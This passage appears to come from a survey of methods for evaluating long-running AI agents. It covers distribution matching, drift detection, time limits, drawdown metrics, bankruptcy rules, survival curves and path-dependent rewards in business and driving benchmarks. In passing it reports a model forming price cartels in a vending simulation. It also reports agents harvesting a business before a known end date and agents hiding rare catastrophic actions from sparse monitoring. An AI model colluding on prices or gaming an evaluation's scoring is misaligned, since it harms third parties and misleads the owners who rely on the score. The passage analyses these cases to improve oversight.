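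In another test, Cornelisse removed every recorded collision and off-road event from real trajectories. The result scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Most of the removed events were probably never real. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 percent of trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 percent an off-road event, and Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. The test therefore mainly shows that simulators can gain points by reproducing errors in the data, rather than that the measure penalizes better-than-human driving.

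Montali and colleagues have good reason to include real mistakes in the reference, since some human drivers are distracted and a self-driving car should meet some of them in simulation. Their paper describes removing collisions from a simulator as trimming the tail of the distribution. A collision should lower the score of a model built to drive a real car, but not always that of a model built to simulate human drivers, because it should sometimes make the mistakes they make.

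### Comparing language-model agents

For language-model agents, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between trajectory distributions has a convenient form. Both agents face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel, and the divergence is a sum over steps:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[the sum over all steps of KL(P's next action ‖ Q's next action)],

where both agents choose from the same history and the average is over runs of P. In the coin example, the two agents don't differ at the first step. At each of the other nine, the committing agent is certain of its action and the flipping agent gives it a chance of one half. The total is 9 × log 2, or 6.2, as in the table. The sum grows with the length of the run, so this comparison also needs runs of similar length, unless the evaluator divides by the number of steps.

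Fujikawa and colleagues measured this divergence for eight models on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Each model ran the tasks and then assigned probabilities to the actions of all the others. They also estimated the divergence without new runs, by having all the models assign probabilities to the same recorded actions. This estimate ranked the 28 pairs of models almost as the direct measurement did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it was typically 7.5 times too high, so it can show which agents are most alike but not how far apart they are.

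They then applied the method based on recordings to 100 open-weight models. In ALFWorld, the five models that the method placed nearest to a given model behaved more like it than the five with the closest success rates did. In three other environments, the two groups were about equally similar to it. The method can't include models whose providers don't reveal the probability the model assigns to a given text. It also can't detect how an agent behaves in situations missing from the recordings, so an agent that behaves normally in the recorded situations and disastrously elsewhere would look safe.

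*mini-psych-agent* (2026) compares language-model agents with people. It trains a neural network to predict human choices in psychological tasks, then scores an agent by the average log-probability that this network gives to the agent's choices. The expected score is

−H − KL(agent ‖ human model) / T,

where H is the average randomness of the agent's choices and T is the number of steps. A high score can therefore come from matching people or simply from being predictable. Suppose people choose option A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. An agent that does the same scores −0.61, while one that always chooses A scores −0.36. The paper accordingly treats its score as a measure of compatibility with human behaviour and not as proof of a match.

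Waymo avoids this problem by reversing the comparison and measuring how probable the human behaviour is under the agents' distribution. A simulator that never produced option B would therefore score badly whenever a person chose it. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied simulations scored 11 percent higher than 32 identical ones from the same model.

Whole trajectories are often too varied to compare directly. *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025) reduces each trajectory to a single behaviour label and describes a crowd by how common each label is. This makes comparison possible with few runs, but it treats trajectories with the same label as identical, however much they differ.

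### Detecting drift

Operators can use the same comparison to check whether an agent's behaviour has changed, which is likely when they replace the underlying model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks and found stable differences in behaviour between models after controlling for the task and the surrounding software.

Checking only results can miss such a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73 percent of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. The paper proposes also monitoring the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledges that this text may not reflect how the agent decides.

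*Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12 measures that compare one period with another. For tool use, it checks how often the agent calls each tool, in what order, and with what settings. The order of actions would distinguish the committing agent from the flipping agent, which frequencies alone would not do.

Before reporting drift, an evaluator has to know how much an unchanged agent varies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) requires this baseline before judging any attempt to stabilise a model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the original agent. One way to apply this rule is to split the original agent's runs into random halves many times and measure the distance between the halves each time. A new version has drifted if the distance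 between its runs and the original's is larger than almost all of those distances, using samples of the same size.

The evaluator should split the data by run, not by step. Over ten runs of ten steps, the committing agent's number of risky actions has a standard deviation of about 16, compared with 5 for the flipping agent. A test that treats the 100 steps as independent assumes a standard deviation of 5, so it would often indicate drift in a committing agent that hadn't changed. Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, an unchanged agent has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one.

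### Choosing a reference

An earlier version of the agent is the easiest reference to use, because it has the same tools and can produce as many runs as the evaluator can afford. But the earlier version may have serious faults. Claude Opus 5, for example, formed price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. If it were the reference, Opus 5.5's better conduct would count as drift, and a successor that kept forming cartels would pass.

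Skilled people are often a poor reference for an agent's method, though a better one for its judgement. A person may read files one at a time while an agent opens twenty at once, and this difference could hide more important ones. Comparing what people and agents achieve at each stage, or which requests they refuse, avoids penalising the agent for its speed. Logs of normal operation are realistic and easy to collect, but they may include incidents that nobody noticed. Any reference needs the same mix of tasks as the trajectories being evaluated, or a week with many refund requests will look like a change in the agent.

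### When a close match is a good sign

The strongest argument for matching a reference distribution is that an agent can satisfy simple safety measures without doing anything useful. Montali and colleagues note that simulated cars can avoid all collisions by standing still. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adds that unrealistic drivers may follow too closely or leave unnaturally large gaps. A collision count misses both habits, but a comparison with human driving would show them without anyone having to define the right gap. Similarly, if an office agent suddenly started emailing strangers, a comparison with its past behavior would show the change even if no rule mentioned email.

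However, the agent that behaves most like people isn't necessarily the safest. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the most realistic driver was SMART, which learns by imitating recorded human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of SMART with drivers that learned mainly by practising among copies of themselves, testing each driver among road users that replayed recorded human movements.

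| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Practice among copies | none | 2.1% |
| Practice, with a penalty for departing from human driving | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

A small amount of matching to human behaviour made the drivers that learned by practice safer. SMART, which relied on pure imitation and used far more human data, had over twice as many at-fault collisions as the method that combined practice with matching. The replayed road users couldn't react to the car, so these rates may not carry over to real traffic. But the results support using human behaviour as a guide to conventions, such as when to give way, and using a separate rule for collisions.

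Matching is weakest at detecting rare catastrophes. If an agent deletes a database in one run out of 1,000, a few hundred test runs will probably contain no deletion, and even if one occurs, the average distance will hardly change. An alarm for any action absent from the reference would catch the deletion, but it would also go off for every harmless new action. Ho and Ermon identified the same problem in exact matching. Restricting the alarm to irreversible actions and new recipients of data would make it more manageable.

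Some traffic researchers already report the two kinds of evidence separately. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) gives rates of abnormal events alongside Waymo's realism score. Someone evaluating an office agent could similarly report how often it breaks each known rule, and use the distance from the reference distribution to choose which of the remaining runs a person should read.

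## Where an episode starts and stops

An episode *terminates* when something in the task ends it, such as a crash or a bankruptcy. The evaluator *truncates* an episode by stopping it while the agent could still continue.

Fan and colleagues use the usual reinforcement learning distinction between *episodic* tasks, which finish when the agent reaches a goal, and *continuing* tasks, which have no final state. Fixing a bug is an episodic task, while running a shop is a continuing one because a shop that is solvent at the end of the year can keep trading. E-Commerce Bench cuts off the shop task after 365 days.

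Whether such a cutoff is a real ending depends on what the owner wants. If the shop's lease expires after a year, nothing after that date matters, but if the year is just a convenient test length, the state of the shop on the last day matters a great deal.

### How a time limit can teach the wrong values

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the discounted return the agent can expect from there on. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards

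r + γ v(s′), or just r if the episode terminated,

where γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the current estimate for the new state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is *bootstrapping*.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in a situation that never changes, and γ is 0.99. The true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. For convenience, the trainer restarts the episode every 50 steps. If the algorithm treats each restart as a termination, one update in 50 pulls the estimate towards 1, as if the agent could receive no further reward. The estimate v settles at about 34, the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × (49/50) × v. The agent would give up this situation for a single reward of 50, although staying is worth 100.

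*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) proposes handling a time limit according to its purpose. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should be able to see how much time remains. If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should still add the estimated value of the last state, as it would if the episode had continued.

They tested both on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move cost 1, and episodes lasted three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. The agent that was given the remaining time went to a goal only if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent trained with the other remedy headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy if the three-step limit isn't part of the actual task.

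The remedies also produced very different behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. With a visible limit of 300 steps, the robot learned to leap just before time ran out, which gained some distance but made it fall. With the remedy for artificial limits, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million. The final leap would help in a race, but a delivery robot that fell this way couldn't do its job.

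Ignoring the distinction sometimes does little damage. Pardo and colleagues note that agents without a clock often perform fairly well, for example when they rarely reach the limit or can infer the time from something they observe, such as the distance covered. The damage was greatest without discounting, when the standard agent's training often collapsed.

Gymnasium, the widely used successor to the toolkit in these experiments, makes this distinction easier to maintain by reporting termination and truncation as separate signals. Pardo and colleagues recommend Tonic, a library whose agents support both remedies.

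Evaluators can make the same mistake by counting every timeout as a failure. E-Commerce Bench stops a run at the end of the year, on bankruptcy, after 4,000 turns, or after three turns in a row without a tool call. All 90 runs ended at the end of the year or in bankruptcy, and the longest took 3,599 turns, so the turn limit didn't affect the results. Other benchmarks should also publish how many runs ended for each reason.

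### What a cut does to a score

Suppose an account's value goes from 100 to 130, falls to 90, and ends at 120. Its maximum drawdown is the fall from 130 to 90, or 31 percent. If an evaluator splits the record between those two values and resets the peak, neither half has a drawdown because the value only rises within each. Adding the two halves' gains of 30 also omits the 40 lost between them, giving a total gain of 60 instead of 20.

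Starting the second half at 130, the closing value of the first, fixes this example but not all cases. If the account goes 100, 130, 110, 90, 120 and the evaluator cuts it at 110, the drawdowns are 15 percent in the first half and 18 percent in the second, even when both halves include the 110. The drawdown over the full episode is still 31 percent, and to get that figure the evaluator has to carry the running peak of 130 across the cut.

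If a run is cut in two, the lower of the two halves' minimums is still the minimum of the whole run. Similarly, the agent broke a rule during the run if it broke one in either half. Drawdown and time below the peak are more sensitive to cuts because they depend on what happened earlier in the run.

The starting point also matters. If an account ends at 120, an evaluator who starts measuring at 130 will report a loss of 8 percent, and one who starts at 90 will report a gain of 33 percent. This is a practical problem when an agent takes over an existing business. To judge the agent, the evaluator should reset the peak to the value at the handover, since the agent didn't cause any earlier fall. The owner, who still lost that money, may want to keep the old peak.

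### Longer runs have deeper falls

Maximum drawdown never decreases as a run continues, and its expected growth rate is known for a random walk. Suppose the value changes at each step by a random amount with a fixed average (the *drift*) and standard deviation. Over a long run of T steps, the expected maximum drawdown grows with the logarithm of T if the drift is upward, with the square root of T if there is no drift, and in proportion to T if the drift is downward.

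For upward drift, Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, proved that the expected value approaches

(σ²/2μ) × [ln(2μ²T/σ²) + 0.577].

Without drift, the expected maximum drawdown is about 1.25 × σ√T. The table gives approximate values for σ = 1, assuming the evaluator watches the curve continuously.

| Steps | Drift of +0.1 per step | No drift | Drift of −0.1 per step |
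|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 40 | 110 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 79 | 410 |
| 16,000 | 32 | 159 | 1,610 |

When a run becomes four times as long, the expected drawdown rises by a fixed 7 units with upward drift, doubles without drift and nearly quadruples with downward drift. A rising account keeps reaching new peaks, and each peak is another chance for a deep fall, but deeper falls are exponentially less likely. A declining account keeps moving further from its old peak.

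Bermin and Holm also consider an asset similar to the S&P 500 share index, with average growth of 10 percent a year and volatility of 20 percent. Its maximum drawdown has a one in ten chance of exceeding 52 percent over 10 years, and the same chance of exceeding 70 percent over 100 years. The asset is equally risky in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the length of the record.

Raw drawdowns from runs of unequal length are therefore not comparable, and neither are ratios based on them. According to CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios* (2013), analysts must compare portfolios' Calmar ratios over exactly the same periods. For the asset above, the expected drawdown is roughly 35 percent over 10 years and 59 percent over 100, so the ratio drops by about 40 percent even though annual growth is the same. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) proposed scaling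 laws for converting such ratios between track records of different lengths.

This kind of conversion is risky for AI agents because it assumes constant drift and volatility. A new shop is usually in more danger in its first month than in its tenth, so its first month alone doesn't reliably predict its drawdown over a full year. It is safer to compare agents over the same period, such as the first 100 days of every run.

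The evaluator also has to choose a unit for episode length. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the simulated year in 432 turns on average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. Both had the same simulated time in which to lose money, but Gemini had about six times as many turns in which to make a mistake. Simulated days are the right unit for drawdown, and turns or tool calls are better for error rates.

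### What agents do near the end

Pardo and colleagues use a small example to show how a known ending changes the best policy. An agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but each later step in the trap subtracts 1. If the episode has a fixed length, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty applies.

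A business simulation that scores only closing cash creates a similar incentive. The agent does best by *harvesting* the business towards the end, meaning it stops investing and collects what existing customers still pay. Chen and colleagues reproduce a cash forecast that Claude Fable 5 wrote on day 469 of its 500 days in CEO-Bench. In it, weekly spending on operations falls from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. These cuts are sensible if the company closes on day 500, but they would alarm an owner who wanted to keep it.

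The approaching end of the episode can't fully explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all their customers in their best runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had none left 80 days before the end. An agent maximizing only closing cash would normally keep profitable customers until their last payment, so either these customers cost more to serve than they paid, or the agent let them go too soon.

Claude Opus 4.8 lost its customers even earlier. Chen and colleagues describe a shift towards harvesting after its early growth, but many customers were leaving anyway. In an analysis the model ran on day 231, one group of about 10,600 customers had come up for renewal and all had cancelled. This looks at least partly like a failure to keep customers, which the closing balance alone can't distinguish from a deliberate harvest.

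In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be judged only on its bank balance after one year, and that unrealised profits don't count. Unsold stock therefore adds nothing to the final score. Cash left in the machine presumably doesn't count either, because the agent has to collect it by hand. An agent that runs down its stock in the last month is following its instructions, so an evaluator shouldn't treat this as short-sightedness.

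Agents can also perform badly near the end of an episode. In E-Commerce Bench, a sale counts only if the agent ships the order, and the simulator cancels any order that waits more than two days. Fan and colleagues found that cancellations cluster in the first and last two weeks of the year. By the end, some agents had stopped shipping orders, losing revenue that would have raised their scores.

### Valuing what is left

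An evaluator who wants the business to continue has to put a value on what the agent leaves behind. Suppose one shop closes the year with 10,000 in cash and nothing else. Another has 9,000 in cash, stock that cost 2,000, and 100 subscribers who each bring in a profit of 10 a month. A tenth of the remaining subscribers leave each month, so their future profit is 1,000 + 900 + 810 + …, which adds up to 10,000.

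| Rule | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Cash, plus stock at 10% of cost | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Cash, plus stock at cost | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Cash, plus stock at cost and future subscriptions | 10,000 | 21,000 |

The last rule adds an estimate of what would have happened after the cut, which is the same remedy used for artificial time limits. Its weakness is that the score depends on the assumptions behind that estimate. If a fifth of the subscribers left each month instead of a tenth, their future profit would be worth 5,000 instead of 10,000. An agent could also exploit the rule by signing up thousands of subscribers at a loss just before the close. A closing cash balance is much harder to dispute, and Andon Labs says it switched to that measure partly so that agents would know exactly what to optimise.

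E-Commerce Bench counts money that the platform still holds when the episode ends, but not unsold stock. The simulator cancels unshipped orders, deducts all refunds due on shipped goods, and then releases the rest of the money. Without the refund step, an agent could hold a huge clearance sale in the last week and finish before the returns arrived.

Another option is to run the simulator for two more months with the agent's last prices and no further decisions, and count what the business earns. This replaces the estimate with a measurement, but only of a business that nobody is managing.

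An evaluator can also remove the known last day by ending each run at random, with a chance of 1 in 365 every day. The agent then always has a reason to plan ahead, and maximising its expected total is equivalent to maximising a discounted return with a factor of 364/365 per day. The drawback is that about 37 percent of runs would last more than a year and 5 percent more than three years, so the evaluator would again have to compare runs of unequal length. The simplest improvement is to keep the cash score and publish the remaining stock and number of customers next to it.

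The value of what is left when the episode ends matters even more in a short test. Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version of CEO-Bench and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

Another possible explanation for the result is that investments in this market pay off too slowly for almost any plan to make a profit in 50 days. In Fable 5's best full-length run, the company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, but the run ended with $12.6 million. An evaluator who stopped it on day 30 would have recorded a 37 percent loss. The rule-based program that beat every model doesn't start advertising until day 20.

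Chen and colleagues chose that program's settings by trying 24 combinations over 500 days. A similar search over 50 days would show whether a profit was possible. If it wasn't, the models' scores should be compared with the smallest achievable loss, not the starting balance.

### Three bankruptcy rules

The business simulations also disagree about when a company has failed.

| Simulation | The run ends early when | Headline score |
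|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than 10 days in a row | average closing balance of five runs |
| E-Commerce Bench | the bank balance is negative for 10 days in a row | average closing assets of five runs, including bankrupt ones |
| CEO-Bench | cash falls below zero once | closing cash of the best of three runs |

A company that is overdrawn for one day and then recovers survives under the first two rules but fails under the third. In E-Commerce Bench, one run by Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 scattered overdrafts and still reached the end of the year. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, but 17 were overdrawn on at least one morning and would have failed under CEO-Bench's rule.

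This recount probably overstates the difference, because agents given a stricter rule might have kept more cash in the bank. They might also have managed better with more information. Agents in E-Commerce Bench are warned that ten overdrawn days in a row mean bankruptcy, but no tool shows them how many they have already had.

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent can give up without going bankrupt. The starting balance of $500 would cover the daily fee for 250 days even if the agent gave up on the first day. An agent that gave up in July with $400 left would reach the end of the year and count as a survivor. A low bankruptcy rate therefore doesn't show that the agents kept working.

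The rules also affect averages. Ending a run at bankruptcy limits how much it can lose, so a bankrupt run lowers the average by little more than one that finishes with almost no money. The average closing balance also does not distinguish a company that fails in January from one that fails in December, although the second operated for almost a full year. The average number of days survived, which Chen and colleagues report for CEO-Bench, shows this difference.

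### Survival curves

The average number of days survived can mislead when the simulation ends before some runs fail. Three models in CEO-Bench average exactly 500 days because all their runs survived to the end of the simulation. Those companies might have lasted longer, so 500 days is a minimum.

A *survival curve* avoids this problem by showing the share of runs that are still going at each point in time. The published averages and spreads in CEO-Bench are detailed enough to work out when each of the 25 bankruptcies happened. Together, the 48 runs give this curve:

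| Day | Runs still in business | Share of all runs | Failed in the previous 100 days, as a share of those still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 92% | 8% |
| 200 | 33 | 69% | 25% |
| 300 | 28 | 58% | 15% |
| 400 | 25 | 52% | 11% |
| 500 | 23 | 48% | 8% |

Combining strong and weak models explains much of why days 100 to 200 look the most dangerous and why companies that survive them seem to become safer. Four models went bankrupt in all three of their runs, mostly during that period. Without these models, the failure rate for the period drops from 25 to 11 percent. A separate curve for each model would be better, but three runs per model are too few to draw one.

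All the surviving runs in CEO-Bench stopped on the same day, so the survival curve is a simple count of the runs still going. When an evaluator stops runs at different times, the usual method is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*. At each failure, it divides the number of runs that survive by the number under observation just before it, and multiplies these fractions together.

Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs. Two fail on day 50. On day 100, the budget runs out for three others and the evaluator stops them. One of the remaining five fails on day 200, and the other four reach day 365. The estimated chance of surviving the year is

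(8/10) × (4/5) = 64 percent.

Counting the three stopped runs as survivors would give 70 percent, and leaving them out would give 4/7, or 57 percent. The estimate uses the stopped runs for the 100 days they were observed and assumes nothing about them afterwards.

The method assumes that the stopped runs were no more likely to fail than the others. If the evaluator stops runs that look hopeless, or if confused agents use up their token budgets faster, that assumption is false and the estimate will be too optimistic. Evaluators can also use the method to estimate the time to the first violation, or to any other event that may not happen before the run ends.

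### When the memory ends but the world continues

An agent can lose parts of its record many times within one long run, because a language model's *context window*, the amount of text it can read at once, is too small to hold a year of tool calls. In E-Commerce Bench, the software deletes at least 60,000 tokens of the oldest tool calls and results whenever the record reaches 120,000 tokens. It did so 1,495 times in 90 runs, or about 17 times per run. The agent can keep up to 20 notes that these deletions don't affect.

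CEO-Bench resets the context more drastically, clearing the agent's whole history of actions at the start of every simulated week and leaving only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Chen and colleagues chose this design because two open-source alternatives didn't manage the context reliably over 500 days. A single episode therefore spans about 70 separate contexts.

When measuring harm or money, the evaluator should set an episode's boundaries by events in the world, not by the agent's context. An owner whose account falls from 130 to 90 has lost 40 whether or not the agent remembers the peak, so the evaluator should carry the running peak across every reset. Similarly, if an agent promises to pay a supplier on Friday and loses the record of the promise on Thursday, the supplier still goes unpaid. A measure that restarted with each context would miss both the loss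 and the unpaid bill.

Resets also matter when assessing the agent's competence. Fan and colleagues found that 746 of 2,180 catalogue and supplier searches repeated a search the agent had already made in the same run. Repeating a search is wasteful if the earlier result is still in the context. If the software has deleted that result, searching again may be the only way to get the information back, although a better agent might have written it down. The repeated-state rate described earlier should therefore count repetitions within one context separately from those that follow a deletion.

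Lost memory may also help explain why agents learn poorly. Fan and colleagues tested whether agents used past prices when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. They measured how far each repeat order's price exceeded the best price the agent had already obtained, and compared the result with a random reordering of the agent's own prices. Only two of the 18 models, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did better than the random order. Fan and colleagues suggest that deletions may be one cause, along with agents' limited use of notes and model weights that stay fixed during a run.

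The amount of deleted text doesn't explain the differences between models very well. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost nearly 19 full context windows of history per run and still beat the random order, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four and did clearly worse than random. What an agent writes down may matter more than how much it loses, but testing this would require running the same model with different context limits.

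Evaluators can look for the effect of resets by marking each one on the value curve and checking whether falls and violations are more common just afterwards. E-Commerce Bench suits this test because its deletions come at irregular times. In CEO-Bench, every reset comes at the start of a new week, when the agent also makes its business decisions, so the test couldn't separate the effects of forgetting from those of the decisions.

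## Turning path measures into rewards

A developer may want to use a path measure to train an agent as well as to evaluate it. This is difficult because most training algorithms use a Markovian reward. As runs B and C showed, such a reward can't depend on an earlier peak unless the state records that peak.

### What a Markovian reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved limits on what Markovian rewards can express for three kinds of task. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks every possible policy correctly, and they don't allow the developer to add to the state description.

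When a task has several objectives, a single reward can express it only if the owner's ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on profit and safety, and the owner ranks them by their worse score. The third policy should come first, but with non-negative weights that add up to 1, it gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5. A single reward also can't express the goal of maximising profit while keeping safety above a threshold, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

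A cautious owner might want the agent to maximise the expected logarithm of its return instead of the expected return. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. No Markovian reward can therefore produce a return equal to the logarithm of the original. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state doesn't record. Exceptions include tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one path.

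The third kind of task depends on what the agent could have done, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". When the environment is known, a developer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward works in all of them. The side-effect measures described earlier, such as relative reachability, are also of this kind.

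Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a demanding standard. A reward that only has to make one chosen policy the best can give 0 for that policy's actions and −1 for all others, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But the developer must already know the policy to write this reward. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

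### Adding memory to the state

Nägele and colleagues get round these limits by adding a summary of past rewards to the state. If F(t) is the objective calculated on the run up to step t, the agent receives

F(t) − F(t − 1)

at each step. The intermediate values cancel, so the payments add up to the final value of the objective minus a starting value. They prove that every policy's expected total then matches its expected score on the objective. The ranking is therefore correct for all policies, and standard training algorithms work without changes.

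For the minimum of a value curve, the agent has to remember the lowest value so far, m(t). The payment is

m(t) − m(t − 1) = min(0, V(t) − m(t − 1)).

Run C (100, 60, 80, 100, 120) receives rewards of −40, 0, 0 and 0. Adding their sum to the starting value of 100 gives the run's minimum, 60. Run B (100, 160, 80, 100, 120) receives 0, −20, 0 and 0, which gives a minimum of 80.

Maximum drawdown is not among their examples, but the same method works with two remembered numbers, the running peak M(t) and the worst fall so far W(t):

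M(t) = max(M(t − 1), V(t))

W(t) = max(W(t − 1), M(t) − V(t))

payment = W(t − 1) − W(t).

W starts at zero, so the rewards add up to minus the maximum drawdown. Run B receives rewards of 0, −80, 0, 0, and run C receives −40, 0, 0, 0. The agent needs M to know how far it has fallen and W to know whether a further fall will bring a negative reward.

Some measures need much more memory. To average the worst 5 percent of drawdowns in a 3,000-step run, the agent must remember the 150 largest. Conditional Expected Drawdown doesn't fit the method directly, because no single run shows which runs are the worst 10 percent. But if m is a run's maximum drawdown, the measure equals

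the minimum over z of { z + E[max(m − z, 0)] / 0.1 }.

For a fixed z, this is an average over single runs, so a developer could train with one value of z, adjust z, and train again.

Nägele and colleagues use a two-step example to show why the memory matters. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with 90 percent probability and −2 otherwise. The score is the lower of the two rewards.

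| First reward | Expected score if it takes the certain 0 | Expected score if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1 |

The best policy gambles after a 1 and takes the certain 0 after a −1, for an average of (0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.15. An agent that can't remember the first reward does best by always gambling, which averages −0.2. An earlier method by Cui and Yu, which doesn't include this memory, always takes the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

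### Better in training, not always in testing

In the spacecraft-landing experiment, Nägele and colleagues compared a penalty on the highest speed with a penalty on the sum of squared speeds. They tested a range of penalty strengths, with five agents for each. Penalizing the highest speed consistently gave a better trade-off between the usual landing reward and the highest speed. This is unsurprising, since only those agents were trained on the highest speed, but it shows that a summed penalty can be a poor substitute for a penalty on the worst moment.

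A second experiment used the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return per period divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Agents traded 11 stock-market sector indices between 2006 and 2021. For each of ten overlapping periods, the researchers trained five agents on five years of data, chose the one with the best results in the following year, and tested it in the year after that.

| Training reward | Sharpe ratio in training | Sharpe ratio in testing |
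|---|---|---|
| Exact Sharpe ratio | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
| Standard step-by-step approximation | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The exact objective performed clearly better in training but made no difference in testing. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to the agents overfitting to peculiarities of the training years. Both ratios fell by about 95 percent between training and testing, so a more accurate objective could hardly have solved the main problem.

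The method can also reward the best state found during a run. In a task that involved simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, the standard agent needed about twice as many training steps as the agent rewarded this way to reach the best performance. Nägele and colleagues suggest that rewarding the best result encourages exploration because the agent loses nothing when a diagram temporarily gets worse. But in runs of many hundreds of steps, learning was slow at first, probably because almost all steps gave no reward. A reward based on maximum drawdown could have the same problem, since it is zero unless the agent's current drawdown exceeds its previous maximum.

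### Rewarding the best moment

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) develops this idea into *maximum-reward learning*, where the agent maximises the highest reward of the run. The method adds the best reward so far to the state, because the better choice can depend on it. Suppose an agent can choose between an even chance of 12 or 0 and an even chance of 9 or 7. If its best reward so far is 6, the first option gives an expected maximum of (12 + 6)/2 = 9 and the second gives 8, so the first is better. If it has earned nothing yet, the figures are 6 and 8, so the second is better.

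In mazes with rewards placed at intervals along the route, standard agents tended to settle for an intermediate reward when the rewards were far apart, while maximum-reward agents still learned to reach the goal. Maximum-reward training also taught a simulated robot arm to push and slide a puck to a target, which the standard version of the same algorithm failed to learn.

This objective suits tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal once. It would be a poor choice for managing an account, since it would rank run B above run A because of a brief peak of 160.

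*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rewards and the state unchanged but changes how the algorithm combines rewards, working backwards from the end of the run. The maximum of a list, for example, is the larger of its first reward and the maximum of the rest. Computing an average this way requires tracking two numbers, the sum and the count.

Maximum drawdown fits this scheme too. Let L be the lowest point the account will reach from now on, relative to its present value, and let D be the largest drawdown still to come. Both are zero at the end of the run. Before a step with gain r, they become

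L = min(0, r + L′) and D = max(D′, −L),

where L′ and D′ are the values after the step. Run B's gains are +60, −80, +20 and +20. Working backwards, D stays at 0 for the last two gains, rises to 80 at the loss, and remains 80 at the start.

This approach is weak in random environments because the policy still can't see past rewards. In the two-step example, it can't average more than −0.2. Tang and colleagues leave a full treatment of random environments to future work. On a portfolio task, they report a test Sharpe ratio of 1.12 ± 0.92, compared with 0.48 ± 0.79 for Nägele and colleagues' method. With only five training runs each and spreads that large, the difference could easily be due to chance.

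*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) uses a version of the Sharpe ratio that requires no memory of earlier steps. It measures risk as the spread of single-step rewards around their long-run average. This spread depends only on the policy's occupancy, not on the order of events.

### Three drawdown penalties

A developer who wants to discourage drawdowns can penalize the agent at each step for the current drawdown, for any increase in it, or only for an increase in the maximum drawdown so far. The table shows each penalty for runs B and C and for a new run, F, which falls twice.

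| Run | Value curve | Level of drawdown, summed | Increases in drawdown, summed | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100, 160, 80, 100, 120 | 80 + 60 + 40 = 180 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 100, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 100, 80, 100, 80, 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 |

The level penalty continues until the account regains its peak, so it penalizes slow recoveries as well as deep falls. The maximum penalty counts only one of run F's two falls.

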